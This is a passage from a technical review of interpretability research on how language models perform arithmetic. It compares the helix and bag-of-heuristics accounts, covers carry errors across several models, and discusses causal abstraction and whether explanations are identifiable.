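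That conclusion nearly restates the failure. When the model is wrong, another token has scored higher than the correct one, so any account in which these neurons write the answer would predict lower support for the correct token, as would the helix account. Knowing which neurons supported the winning token would be more informative, but the comparison covers only the correct one. The count of matching neurons is the more surprising result. A label shows that a neuron tends to respond to a class of problems, but the number of neurons whose labels fit a particular problem evidently doesn't indicate whether the model will solve it.

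### Misses by ten in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's wrong answers. The model failed on 19.5% of 10,000 sums, and in more than half of those cases it answered with a number. Of these numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

One possible cause is a forgotten carry, which would turn 27 + 35 into 52. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the units digits add up to 10 or more. A chi-squared test found no significant difference between these errors and the others. The test drew on at least 975 wrong numbers, enough that a strong effect should have shown up.

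Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect that the errors arise when the model turns the helix for the sum into logits. GPT-J's final logits across the numbers from 0 to 198 most often have a dominant period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer also get high logits. A straight line fitted to the logits nearly always slopes downwards, meaning that smaller numbers tend to get higher logits. This would explain why GPT-J's answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high, and why it fails more often on large operands.

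The helix fits these errors well. In the earlier calculation with four equal waves, the strongest alternatives to 158 below 200 were also 10 away from it. Those waves also couldn't distinguish 158 from 258, yet misses by 100 are not among GPT-J's most common errors. This may be because many of the neurons that write its answers promote tokens with a period of 200, which puts numbers that differ by 100, such as 28 and 128, on opposite sides of a circle.

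However, rules based on the last digit would also give the logits a period of 10. The error analysis supports the claim that GPT-J has no separate carrying step more strongly than the claim that it uses waves rather than rules.

Error rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-J solves only 23% of the sums that Nikankin and colleagues used. Their operands went up to 300, and their prompts lacked the instruction "Output ONLY a number", which Kantamneni and Tegmark added because it improved the results.

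### Looking one column ahead

Carrying is harder to avoid for a model that writes its answer one digit at a time. To complete "147 + 255 =", it must write the hundreds digit first. That digit is 4, not 3, because 7 + 5 carries into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models estimate the carry from the next column alone. Let *t* be the sum of the digits in that column, and let *c* be the largest carry that the column could itself receive, which is 1 when adding two numbers and 3 when adding four. The carry that the model needs is then either

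⌊*t*/10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + *c*)/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values agree, the model knows the carry. If they differ, it has to guess. With two numbers they differ only when *t* is 9, as in 147 + 255.

The researchers tested this on three models that split numbers into single digits, with 100 problems for each kind of carry. The table gives the share of problems on which the hundreds digit was correct.

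| Case | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Units carry, tens don't | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens add up to 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors fall where the hypothesis predicts. But all three models must be using some information about whether the units carry, though unreliably. A model that ignored the units column would treat the last two cases alike. If it predicted a carry 70% of the time, it would get about 70% right in one case and 30% in the other, so its two scores should add up to roughly 100%. The actual scores add up to 148%, 143% and 174%.

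The next column predicts the carry less reliably when more numbers are added. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds column could be 2 or 3, depending on the units. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with a one-column lookahead would get at most 97.4% of first digits right with two numbers, 87.8% with four and 54.0% with eleven. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma roughly follows these limits, then drops below them when there are many numbers.

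The curve is approximate because the calculation treats all column sums as equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases, rather than the 1 in 19 that the calculation assumes, so the ceiling for two numbers should be about 95%. Gemma-2-9B gets 98.8% of first digits right, which is further evidence that it uses more than one column.

Llama 3 doesn't have this problem with three-digit sums. It gets the hundreds digit right in 99 to 100% of problems in all five cases, because it produces the whole answer as one token. The problem returns with six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the first token has to include a carry that starts in the tens column. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 48% of sums like this one, and 67% of sums where the hundreds column carried by itself. One column of lookahead should have been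 enough for that last group, so the hypothesis explains only part of the decline.

### Carries that are nearly whole numbers

A model could do better than guessing if it had a rough estimate of everything to the right of the current digit. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose this for Qwen3-4B, which also uses single-digit tokens. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and defined a quantity called the carry potential:

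Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 256 + 142, Φ is 0.98, so the carry is 0.

According to Wen and colleagues, the model estimates Φ with some random error, and the carry comes out wrong when the error pushes the estimate past a whole number. Mistakes should then be common when Φ is close to 1 or 2 and rare when it is near 1.5. Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors follow this pattern, and the predicted curve fits them with an *R*² of 0.80 if the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a model would get the carry wrong about a third of the time in both 147 + 255 and 256 + 142. Mistral and Gemma-2-2B also do much worse than usual in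 the two hard cases, but better than a coin toss.

Another experiment suggests that the carry is the weak point. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the current column's sum from the final layer and another to read the carry, then calculated each digit of the answer from the two readings. They got 86.7% of the digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they supplied the true carry, but only to 90.5% with the true column sum.

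They also moved final-layer vectors in the direction of a higher carry, which changed the model's output from 4 to 5. Vectors close to the boundary needed a smaller shift. This intervention is weaker evidence about how the model carries, because the final layer feeds the output directly, and moving the vectors along any direction that separates 4 from 5 would have a similar effect.

Neither main account predicted these patterns, though both can accommodate them. Φ measures size, so the helix's linear term or a long wave could represent it, but the helix account includes no step that rounds Φ down. The list of heuristic types also has no rule for carrying. Such a rule is hardly necessary for single-token sums, because a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 responds to a total that already includes any carry.

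Wen and colleagues contrast the arrangement of digits in the final layer of Qwen3-4B with a clock face, because 0 and 9 lie far apart there, whereas they would be adjacent on a ten-digit clock. Part of the evidence is a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that can distort distances. When Du and colleagues steered neurons in Llama3-8B to change one digit into another, 9 and 0 behaved like neighbours.

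### One group of neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic*, from the research group that proposed the lookahead limit, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Copying one group changed only the intended digit of a sum in 44 to 54% of cases in OLMo 2 7B and 15 to 33.5% in Llama 3 70B. The separation isn't complete. In Llama 3 8B, copying the units neurons raised the probability of the intended answer by 30.9 percentage points, but it also added 10.6 points to the probability of an answer in which both the units and the tens digit changed.

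Some neurons in these groups look like heuristics for their group's digit. Neuron 136 in layer 19, from the units group, responds to whether the result is even. Neuron 2705 in layer 23, from the hundreds group, fires for results from 900 to 999.

The researchers infer that carry information is probably handled outside the units neurons of Llama 3 8B. They copied these neurons' activations from 347 + 415, where the units carry, into 347 + 231. If the neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability moved mostly to 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit. However, the researchers had selected the neurons using only sums without carries, so they could have missed neurons that respond to carrying.

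In Gemma-2-9B, Baeumel and colleagues found that the tens neurons do pass on a carry. They copied these neurons' activations from 347 + 482 into 347 + 231 while the model was producing the hundreds digit. The probability of the original digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. The difference from Llama makes sense because Llama has to produce all three digits at once, whereas Gemma needs only to know whether the tens carry when it produces the hundreds digit.

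### Other operations

The helix account was developed for addition and fits other tasks less consistently. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their replacement test on GPT-J with five other tasks, each with one varying number, *a*, and again measured the rise in the correct answer's logit.

| Task | Model's own vector | Nine PCA components | Helix | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
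| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| *x* in *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix recovers 95% of the effect of the model's own vector for subtraction, compared with 86% for addition. In the division and multiplication tasks, it recovers less than PCA and little or no more than the polynomial, so the periodic part seems to contribute little there.

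The choice of periods may be one reason. The last digit of *a* − 23 depends only on the last digit of *a*, which the period-10 circle supplies. The last digit of 1.5*a* depends on more than that, since 2 becomes 3 but 12 becomes 18. It repeats with period 20 for even *a*, and the last digit of *a*/5 repeats with period 50 for multiples of 5. The fitted helix has neither period, so GPT-J would have to compute these digits from the much smaller differences in angle on the period-100 circle, or from information outside the helix.

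This can't explain the result for the equation, whose answer is *a*. The helix recovers only 68% of the effect there, and PCA does little better. When GPT-J repeats a number, it may rely more on the token's identity than on the number's size or remainders.

The table also doesn't show how GPT-J carries out any of these operations, because it covers only how the model represents one operand. No one has traced a Clock for division or multiplication through the model's layers, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for addition.

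The heuristic account applies more broadly than the helix account, covering all four operations in Llama3-8B. This is partly because it has few constraints. Each operation can have its own neurons and mixture of rules, whereas the helix account relies on a single formula that can fail.

The average overlap of 54% is a share of all the neurons important for either of two operations, so it understates how much they have in common. Two lists of 200 with this overlap share about 140 neurons, so roughly 70% of the important neurons for one operation also matter for the other. The shared neurons could be those that turn a finished result into an answer token, which all four operations require. *Modular Arithmetic* reports a much lower overlap between addition and subtraction. Of the 100 highest-ranked neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, the two operations share 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens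 and 19.8% for the hundreds. The two results are compatible because this ranking doesn't account for a neuron's effect on the answer.

### Even and odd digits in multiplication

The newest evidence about errors is *Close enough?* (October 2026), in which Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit problems up to three-digit by four-digit problems. They first tested whether noisy carries explain Qwen3.5-2B's errors in two-digit multiplication. The addition model's best fit had an *R*² of −1.74, which is worse than assuming a constant error rate. Carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. The carry potential stays below 3 when adding three numbers but reaches 17 for 99 × 99.

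Errors in the tens digit followed a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got this digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity. This pattern disappeared in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where 64% and 85% of wrong digits, respectively, were off by one. The model writes those digits first, before it has produced any of the columns that carry into them.

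Bolton and colleagues connect the matching parity to Fourier features, and a calculation supports this connection. Suppose a model scores candidate digits by adding three equal waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. The correct digit scores 3, digits two or four steps away score 0.5, those one step away score 0.12, and all others score below zero. The strongest wrong candidates therefore have the same parity as the correct digit. With the period-10 wave alone, the strongest wrong candidates would be the correct digit's immediate neighbours.

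This argument works for a code that represents single digits, but not for the helix of the whole product. A period-2 wave in the product tracks only whether the units digit is even, so it gives no information about the tens digit. A strong rule for "this digit is even" would produce the same errors. Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so they can't tell which of these mechanisms the network uses.

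The effect may also be limited to certain models. The share of wrong tens digits with the correct parity was 69.5% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but it was at chance level in Llama-3.2-3B (45.2%) and Gemma-4-E2B (44.0%). Bolton and colleagues note that Llama and Gemma solved only 25.0% and 28.8% of the problems and may often have been guessing. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3.5-2B solved only 26.5% of three-digit multiplications, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity.

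### What single-digit tokens would change

Tokenisation alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Gemma splits numbers into digits, as Qwen does. Bolton and colleagues also put spaces between the digits to make Llama read them one at a time, and the effect still didn't appear.

Tokenisation changes the task, however, because a model that tokenises each digit separately can leave later digits for later steps. When two such models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, produce the hundreds digit, linear probes recover the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, whereas in Llama 3 they recover all three digits with high accuracy.

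Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models with single-digit tokens, because the methods people use to add depend on separating the digits. Single-digit tokens also make memorisation more practical, because adding one column means combining two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which gives only 200 cases. A network that stored all 200 could add numbers of any length if it found the right digits and carry for each column. The errors in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen suggest that finding the carry is the harder part.

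## Are the two accounts rivals or descriptions at different levels?

The two accounts conflict only if they explain the same thing, and the two main papers overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama3-8B arithmetic problems without instructions, using numbers up to 300 and four operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark put an instruction before each problem, used numbers below 100, and traced the model's computation only for addition, mostly in GPT-J.

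| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Prompt | four tokens, such as "226 - 68 =" | an instruction, then the sum |
| Operands | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Operations traced | addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | addition |
| GPT-J's accuracy, addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| GPT-J's accuracy, subtraction | 9% | 89.6% (only *a* − 23) |
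| Llama's accuracy, addition | 97% (Llama3-8B) | 98.0% (Llama3.1-8B) |

GPT-J's scores differ greatly between the two papers. The added instruction and the smaller numbers both seem to help, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

Both teams ran their patching experiments only on problems that the model solves. In one study, GPT-J solves less than a quarter of the additions, and small numbers are probably overrepresented among those. In the other, it solves four fifths of a much easier set.

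The teams also looked at different layers. Nikankin and colleagues began their neuron analysis at the first layer where a probe could read the answer, which is layer 17 in GPT-J. On the helix account, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. If that is right, the neuron analysis left out much of the stage where GPT-J adds, but included all of the stage where it turns the sum into logits.

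Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 693 neurons account for 80% of their selected neurons' direct effect on GPT-J's logits, and that 84% of these come after layer 18. Many of GPT-J's heuristic neurons could therefore be the neurons that read the sum in the helix account. Neither paper reports how much the two sets overlap.

### What the researchers say about each other

The bag-of-heuristics paper predates the helix paper, so its comments on Fourier features concern Zhou and colleagues' study of GPT-2-XL. Nikankin and colleagues call that study's findings significant but "only a partial view". They object that it examined only addition and used fine-tuned models. Arithmetic in general, they say, involves other features too, as well as heuristics that build on the Fourier features. They therefore treat Fourier features as part of the mechanism rather than a rival to it.

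Kantamneni and Tegmark contrast the two accounts more sharply. They summarise the earlier paper as claiming that models use heuristics "rather than a definite algorithm", and present their own results as striking evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn complex mathematical algorithms. But they acknowledge that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble".

The helix paper presents the helix of *a* + *b* in its main text as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock, but in an appendix it describes Llama3.1-8B as likely using modified algorithms. The two papers therefore disagree most about Llama, the model family for which the helix paper has the weakest evidence.

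Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, sorts the field into an algorithmic camp, which includes the helix paper, and a heuristic camp, which includes the bag of heuristics, plus a third line of work on abstract number representations. Zhou and colleagues' study doesn't fit this scheme well. Yan cites it in one place as support for heuristics and in another as part of the third line, although it describes the same kind of waves as the helix paper. Yan seems to classify studies more by the word they use for the mechanism than by their findings.

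*Arithmetic in the Wild* explains addition in Llama-3.1-8B with both clusters of neurons and Fourier features, so it doesn't side with either account. It also criticises earlier work on number geometry, including the helix paper, for not showing how models implement that geometry or compute with it. This criticism is only partly fair to Kantamneni and Tegmark, because they replaced GPT-J's number vectors with vectors fitted to a helix and showed that the model uses the helix. They didn't show which operation it performs on those vectors.

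The dispute is partly about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues mean a procedure that gives the right answer for every input, such as the column addition that children learn. Kantamneni and Tegmark mean a describable series of operations on variables, even if the model carries it out inaccurately. GPT-J gets a fifth of its sums wrong, so it isn't running an algorithm by the stricter standard, even if it uses the Clock. A well-organised bag of heuristics would count as an algorithm by the looser standard.

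### When two descriptions are compatible

The theory of causal abstraction offers a more precise way to compare the accounts. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare a neural network to the weather or an economy, which have many small variables that we understand by grouping them into fewer large ones. They ask when such a simplified description is faithful to the system and when it is only plausible.

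The answer depends on interventions. Suppose a simplified model has a variable *V*, such as "the sum", and a researcher claims that certain parts *P* of the network realise it. The researcher then compares two results:

- the simplified model's answer to one problem, after setting *V* to the value it has in another problem
- the network's answer to the first problem, after copying the activity of *P* from the second

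If the two answers always agree, the description holds exactly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures how faithful an approximate description is by the share of cases in which the answers agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise treats a score of 100% as exact abstraction.

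Several descriptions of one network can pass this test, because a coarse description can group variables that a finer one separates. For example, a description of a computer program and a description of the voltages in the chip running it can both be true.

In the simplest model of the helix account, a single variable, *S* = *a* + *b*, lies between the operands and the answer, and the helix directions at the "=" position encode it. If this model is right, copying the coordinates along those directions from 41 + 12 into 27 + 35 should make GPT-J answer 53. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a related test, inserting fitted helices at this position, but they measured how much the correct answer's logit rose rather than how often GPT-J's answer matched the predicted one.

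*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports matches in nearly all additions when the result was swapped just after the MLP in layer 18. This shows that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for the sum. It doesn't show that the variable is a helix, because an optimiser found the subspace that was swapped.

A model with only *S* doesn't specify how the network computes the sum. On the stronger Clock account, the network adds the angles for each period separately. A researcher could test this by giving 27 the short-period angles of 24 while leaving its period-100 angle and linear part unchanged. The short periods would then indicate a last digit of 9 (from 4 + 5), while the rest would still indicate a sum of about 62, so the answer to 27 + 35 should become 59. The helix paper replaces whole helices and reports no test of this kind.

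The variables in a bag of heuristics are the rules, each of which either applies to a problem or doesn't. In the invented scheme, four rules single out 158 for "226 - 68". If a researcher copies only the range neurons from "300 - 45", whose answer is 255, the rules become "240 to 270", "ends in 8", "tens digit 5" and "even", and only 258 satisfies all four.

A wave description predicts the same answer, because 258 is the number closest to 255 that ends in 8. If Llama3-8B did answer 258, the experiment would support both accounts, and we would not need to choose between them.

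The two descriptions are fully compatible if every heuristic neuron's activation depends only on the helix coordinates and these neurons together affect the answer as the wave description predicts. The helix would then be a coarser description of the same neurons. If some neurons respond to information that the helix lacks, such as whether a result is a multiple of 13, the helix description is incomplete. Changing the helix would not change those neurons, and the network's answer would sometimes differ from the predicted one.

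The same framework makes the idea of an ensemble precise. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes one network by combining several simplified models. For example, GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100, so one model might describe sums of numbers below 100 and another sums of larger numbers.

### Three separate disagreements

People who ask whether a model uses heuristics or an algorithm may be asking what the basic units are, whether there is a compact rule for how they combine, or whether the procedure generalises. Treating the two accounts as descriptions at different levels removes only the disagreement about units.

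Nikankin and colleagues divide the model's activity into neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark divide it into directions in the residual stream. A neuron in GPT-J takes a weighted combination of those directions as input, so any statement about its input can be put in the terms of either account. It also isn't a problem that one neuron may serve several variables at once. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory of causal abstraction to allow variables spread over overlapping sets of small parts, which they say earlier theories couldn't handle. A neuron with labels for both a range and a tens digit can thus help to realise waves with two different periods.

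Whether the units combine according to a compact rule is a factual question. The helix paper's neuron formula isn't especially compact by itself, since it has 27 adjustable values per neuron, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 fitted neurons. A label such as "result between 150 and 180" needs only two numbers for its limits and perhaps two more for the neuron's high and low activation, but it predicts that activation less exactly.

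We can describe the neurons more briefly than by listing each one's rule only if there are regularities across them. In Yip and colleagues' small networks, for example, a neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, so if we know how a neuron responds to its inputs, we also know how it affects the output. A patchwork of rules would have no such regularity, so a researcher would have to list them one by one.

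The evidence of this kind for language models is only partial. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons in GPT-J often write with the same period that they read, as do the neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* identified in layer 18. But matching periods are a weaker regularity than matching phases. Nobody has reported whether the thousands of later neurons in Llama3-8B cover the phases evenly or leave gaps.

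Whether the procedure generalises also has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from whether an account calls the procedure a heuristic or an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the failures of heuristics with the theoretical robustness of a genuine algorithm, but an algorithm like the Clock makes mistakes if its angles are imprecise, and a large enough collection of heuristics may make very few. Llama3-8B, their main example of heuristics, misses 3% of additions with operands up to 300, while GPT-J, the main example of the Clock, misses 19.5% of additions with operands below 100.

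A better test would use problems unlike those in the training data. Yan cites experiments in which models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. This result is ambiguous, since a model may fail to recognise the symbols and never reach the addition step. Errors can also occur after the addition. When Llama-3.1-8B made mistakes on calendar problems, it often had the right sum but named the wrong month.

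The answer would affect how developers try to improve these models. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, and that adjusting a finished model's activations may not be enough. If GPT-J's errors arise mostly when it converts a good helix into logits, as Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect, changing only its last layers might help.

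### Do narrow neurons rule out an algorithm?

A model can use an algorithm even if each of its neurons follows a crude rule. A computer chip, for example, can add two binary digits using one gate that outputs 1 when the digits differ and another that outputs 1 when both are 1. Each gate responds to one simple pattern and can't add by itself, but a chip with enough of them adds without error. Similarly, in the small networks that learned modular addition, each neuron fires on a broad set of problems, while the whole layer computes an exact sum.

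The heuristics' contributions form an unordered sum. The Clock's last step is also an unordered sum, with one term for each period, so this property doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

Irregularity would be better evidence against an algorithm. No short description could cover all of Llama3-8B's arithmetic if it had many neurons for some ranges and none for others, or if its rules worked for one pair of operands and failed for a similar pair with no pattern to the exceptions. Nikankin and colleagues report neurons that fail to fire on problems that fit their labels. However, they acknowledge that the labels come from a fixed list of human-defined patterns, so some apparent exceptions may come from the list and not from the model.

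### Does a circle show that the model rotates it?

The opposite inference goes from geometry to computation. If a model stores numbers on circles, it presumably adds by rotating them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tests this inference on months, weekdays and hours. Llama-3.1-8B places the days of the week on a circle, which would be well suited to finding the day three days after Wednesday. If the model used this circle, the circle should be present at the last token around layer 18, where the model combines the day with the number of days to add.

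The researchers trained probes at every layer to find the circle, and found it reliably at the token that names the starting day. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though swapping experiments had shown that layer 18 produces information about the answer. The model is also bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24, which would be strange if rotating such circles were its normal method.

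The failed probe doesn't prove that the circle is absent, because the researchers searched only the five directions with the most variation. But the copying experiments between months and ordinary sums support the same conclusion. A model can contain a clear, regular shape without computing with it at the decisive step.

This doesn't refute the helix account, since the same study found that the model uses other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. But each circle needs its own causal test, and even a circle that passes may not show which operation the model performs on it. In small networks, for example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms used the same circles.

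A similar mistake is to assume that a model uses every intermediate quantity a probe can read. Yan trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that detected nearly every carry by about layer 19, roughly the layer at which the sum also became readable. Yan takes this as support for a structured, "computation-like" process. But the operands and the sum together determine whether a carry occurred, so a probe might detect carries in a model that never used them. Yan accepts that the evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the model carries.

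### When more than one explanation passes

The discussion so far has assumed that a good enough test would rule out all but one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that this assumption can fail even in tiny networks. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it means that the data allow only one value for a quantity, and ask whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation.

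One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. These methods give the same outputs but use different intermediate variables.

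The network is so small that the researchers could check every possible set of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of each in several places. When they started from parts of the network instead, they found many sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each of these had several valid interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpreting a model, "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". Nikankin and colleagues arrived at the bag of heuristics by where-then-what, locating the important neurons and then looking for patterns in them. The helix paper is closer to what-then-where, since it proposes a formula and an algorithm and then looks for the layers and components that fit. According to Méloux and colleagues, neither approach guarantees a unique result.

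They count two explanations as conflicting only if both explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different computations, so explanations at different levels of abstraction don't conflict. The two arithmetic papers aren't in strict conflict as published, because they explain different sets of problems using different strategies.

Their result still weakens each paper's case for its own account. In the XOR network, rival explanations had perfect scores. Neither the helix nor the heuristic labels scored perfectly in the arithmetic experiments, so alternatives are even harder to rule out there.

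It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. XOR has only four possible inputs. The helix paper uses 10,000 sums, so a wrong explanation has many more chances to fail. But a language model also has far more neurons and directions in which a researcher might find a good fit by accident.

One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept any explanation that lets us predict or control the network, rather than insisting on a single one. Both accounts have some value by that standard. The heuristic account led Du and colleagues to look for neurons that could change a chosen digit, and the helix account helps explain why GPT-J tends to miss by exactly 10. Another response is to require several independent kinds of evidence. The periodic layer-18 neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which the researchers selected without Fourier probes, meet this requirement better than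 most of the evidence.

Researchers can also look for an intervention for which the candidate accounts predict different results. Suppose a model has one neuron for each last digit, and an experimenter activates only the neurons for 7 and 9, at equal strength. If each neuron independently promotes only numbers ending in its own digit, the intervention should promote numbers ending in 7 and 9 equally and should not promote numbers ending in 8.

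If the neurons instead write waves with a period of 10, each also promotes nearby digits, 0.81 times as strongly one step away and 0.31 times as strongly two steps away. Numbers ending in 8 then score 1.62, while those ending in 7 or 9 score 1.31. The model should therefore favour numbers ending in 8, even though the neuron for 8 is off.

Neither main paper reports this experiment. Du and colleagues found that nearby digits are easier to exchange than distant ones, which favours the wave account. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the outputs of GPT-J's neurons are too complicated for simple waves to describe well, so a real model might give a result between the two predictions.
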